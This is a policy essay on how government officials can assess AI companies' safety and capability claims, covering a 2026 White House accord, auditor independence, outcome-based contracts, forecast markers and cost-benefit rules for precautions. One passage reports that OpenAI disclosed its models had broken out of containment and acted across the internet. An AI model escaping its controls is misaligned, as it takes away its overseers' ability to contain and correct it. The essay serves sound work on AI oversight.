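On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

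The companies added dates in December. By the end of that month, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract in December, even if the audit is far from finished.

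A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Charlie Bullock made this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, and it applies equally to the accord. For example, OpenAI presents its November pilot as part of its commitments under the accord, but it had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of the four groups it chose for the pilot, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an official should not treat it as an independent auditor.

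METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment. It accepts access and free use of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. These rules are sensible, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to give it access, and a small nonprofit can't audit every developer.

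We think it would be better if the companies paid into a common fund and the government chose the auditors. Then an auditor would not lose a client for finding something bad. But governments have interests too. An administration that was counting on AI for economic growth might prefer a lenient auditor, and one that was feuding with a company might prefer a hostile one. Drawing auditors at random from an approved list would make it harder for an administration to get the auditor it wanted.

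Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Officials should read the proposal but also get one from somebody who will not be audited.

Government staff must also be able to judge what an auditor tells them. The Army had few people who could do this for the FCS network. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason doesn't apply to officials who would keep the evidence confidential, so a government could ask for the full version. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. An agency without technical staff would gain very little from reading it.

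### Paying for results

A government can check cost and schedule promises differently, by paying only when the seller delivers, so that the seller bears the loss if a promise was false. Boeing could earn most of its FCS fee before the Army saw what the prototypes could do. Palantir, by contrast, offered the Army a fixed price.

A government that pays for results also has to discourage useless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency pays an AI company $10,000 for each real flaw its model finds in the agency's software, and that checking each report costs the agency $1,000. If 90 percent of the reports are right, each real flaw costs about $11,100. If only 10 percent are right, each costs $20,000, because the agency has to check an average of ten reports to find one real flaw.

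The agency can fix this by charging the company $1,000 for each false report. Because the company then covers the cost of false reports, each real flaw costs the agency $11,000 however accurate the model is. A company that has been honest about its model's accuracy can accept these terms more easily than one that has exaggerated it.

The agency now has an incentive to reject reports, since each rejection saves it money. The contract therefore needs a definition of a real flaw that both sides accept beforehand, and preferably an outside referee. Companies also learn to produce whatever the contract pays for, such as reports of many small flaws when the agency needed to find a few large ones.

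Some projects are too uncertain for this approach. If nobody knows whether a technology is possible, a sensible company will refuse to bear all the risk or charge a great deal for it, and a small company may not have the money to wait for payment. The government then has to pay for the effort, as the Army did with FCS, but it can pay in small stages and stop after any of them. No payment scheme helps with a forecast or warning from a company that isn't selling the government anything.

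### Markers fixed in advance

An official can test a long-range forecast early by asking what should happen along the way if it is right. Ryan Greenblatt had to work out such markers himself for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. A government could ask the company to write them down. It should also ask for each marker's date and probability, and the name of whoever will decide whether it has come true.

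A good marker is an event that the company expects and its doubters don't. Suppose an official gives a company's forecast a 30 percent chance of being right. The company names an event that has an 80 percent chance of happening by June if the forecast is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, the official should raise the estimate to about 63 percent, and if it doesn't, lower it to about 10 percent. If the event were 80 percent likely either way, the official would learn nothing from it.

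The two sides also need to agree on how to measure the marker. METR's analysis of benchmark scores suggested that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If Anthropic had predicted 1.5 without naming a method, both the company and its critics could have claimed to be right.

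A marker can also be met without the outcome it was supposed to predict. AI was writing over 90 percent of the code at Anthropic by September 2026, but people still led most of the company's AI research. Several markers that measure different things are safer than one, especially if outsiders do the measuring.

Companies that don't want competitors to see their markers could give them to an official in confidence, or publish a cryptographic hash, as Anthropic did with its undisclosed software flaws, and reveal the text later. Markers can still come too late, because an official who has to decide next week can't use one the company expects in six months.

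### Acting before the evidence arrives

An official who can't find out in time whether a claim is true can still compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it might prevent. A precaution is worth taking when:

probability that the claim is true × loss the precaution would avoid > cost of the precaution

The loss in this rule is only the damage that the precaution would prevent. If an attack would cost $5 billion and a precaution would prevent a fifth of that, the official should use $1 billion as the loss.

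Suppose a company warns that within a year criminals will have AI that can break into old government computer systems. The official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this is true. The figures below are illustrative.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss avoided if the claim is true | Expected saving at 10 percent | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse the response to an attack | $1 million | $50 million | $5 million | 2 percent |
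| Update software and restrict access | $30 million | $1 billion | $100 million | 3 percent |
| Replace the old systems as well | $2 billion | A further $3 billion | $300 million | 67 percent |

The official should rehearse and update, but should not replace the systems. These choices stay the same for any probability between 3 and 67 percent that the company's claim is true. Colleagues who put the chance at 5 percent and at 50 percent therefore don't have to settle how far to discount the company's word.

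Replacing the systems may become worthwhile later. Suppose an independent test is nine times as likely to support the claim when the claim is true as when it is false. A positive result would raise the official's confidence in the claim from 10 percent to 50 percent, still too low to justify replacement. A second, unrelated test with the same result would raise it to 90 percent, which is high enough. The official can wait for these results unless replacement takes so long that it has to start now to prevent anything.

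The rule treats a $10 billion loss as exactly ten times as bad as a $1 billion loss, but a government may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. The cost also has to include what other people lose. The Commerce Department spent very little when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but the company's customers lost the use of them.

### Can vendors inflate the stakes?

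If officials multiply a probability by a loss, a company can get their attention by describing a larger loss. A warning of a $500 billion disaster could seem to justify a hundred times as much spending as a warning of a $5 billion disaster, even if neither came with any evidence.

The official can prevent some of this by getting the loss figure from the agency that runs the old computers, which knows better than an AI company what a week without them would cost.

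The probability should also usually fall as the claim grows. An official who gives a $5 billion loss a 10 percent chance has no reason to give a $500 billion loss the same chance just because the company named a bigger number. If the probability of the larger loss is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $500 million in both cases, and the company gains nothing by exaggerating. But the probability may not fall in exact proportion to the claim, so this is a reason for suspicion, not a complete answer.

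The official can also ask who benefits from the precaution. Software updates are useful even if the company is wrong, and the company may earn nothing from them. If the company recommends buying its own product, or passing a rule that its rivals would struggle to meet, the official should want more evidence.

People who oppose a precaution can exaggerate the harm it would do in the same way. CGTN (2026) reported in June that David Sacks had called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". An official should ask for an estimate of the harm a particular rule would do, just as they should for a particular danger.

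The objection is hardest to answer when a company warns of human extinction. No agency has records from which to estimate that loss, and even a tiny probability of it seems to justify almost any expense. We don't think the rule is much use here unless somebody can show that a precaution would reduce the danger, and even a sincere warning about extinction is not evidence that a proposed law would prevent it.

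### Preparation and commitment

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, a vice-president of RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million excellent programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), recommended that national security officials learn what the technology can currently do, look for ways to use it, and plan for contingencies. It did not depend on such an announcement being true or imminent.

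All of this costs little compared with a weapons programme. For the second recommendation, Mitre wanted the government to set up enough computing power and suitable networks, and to let the people who would use AI experiment with it. The experiments would also give officials their own evidence on the companies' claims. If the claims were exaggerated, the government could stop, having lost some money and staff time.

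The case for contingency plans looks stronger now than it did then. Mitre raised the possibility of an AI that could "break out of the box" and act across the internet. Sixteen months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done this. The administration did not announce until October that companies must report such incidents immediately. A government could have written that rule in advance at almost no cost, even if officials had thought an escape unlikely.

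The June 2026 executive order contains another fairly cheap precaution. CGTN reports that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities and ways to fix them. Fixing software is worthwhile whether or not AI companies are right about how soon attackers will have better tools.

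The Army spent around $14 billion on FCS, a plan that depended on immature technologies. It could have found out for far less money whether the network worked before designing lightly armoured vehicles that depended on it.

Cheap preparations can add up and become hard to end. A government that spends $30 million on each of 100 warnings has spent $3 billion, so it should favour steps that help against several dangers at once. Small projects also acquire staff, suppliers and supporters in Congress, who will resist ending them. A planned review may not happen, as GAO found with the second decision review ordered for FCS. A preparation is easier to reverse if its funding expires on a fixed date unless someone outside the project makes the case for more.
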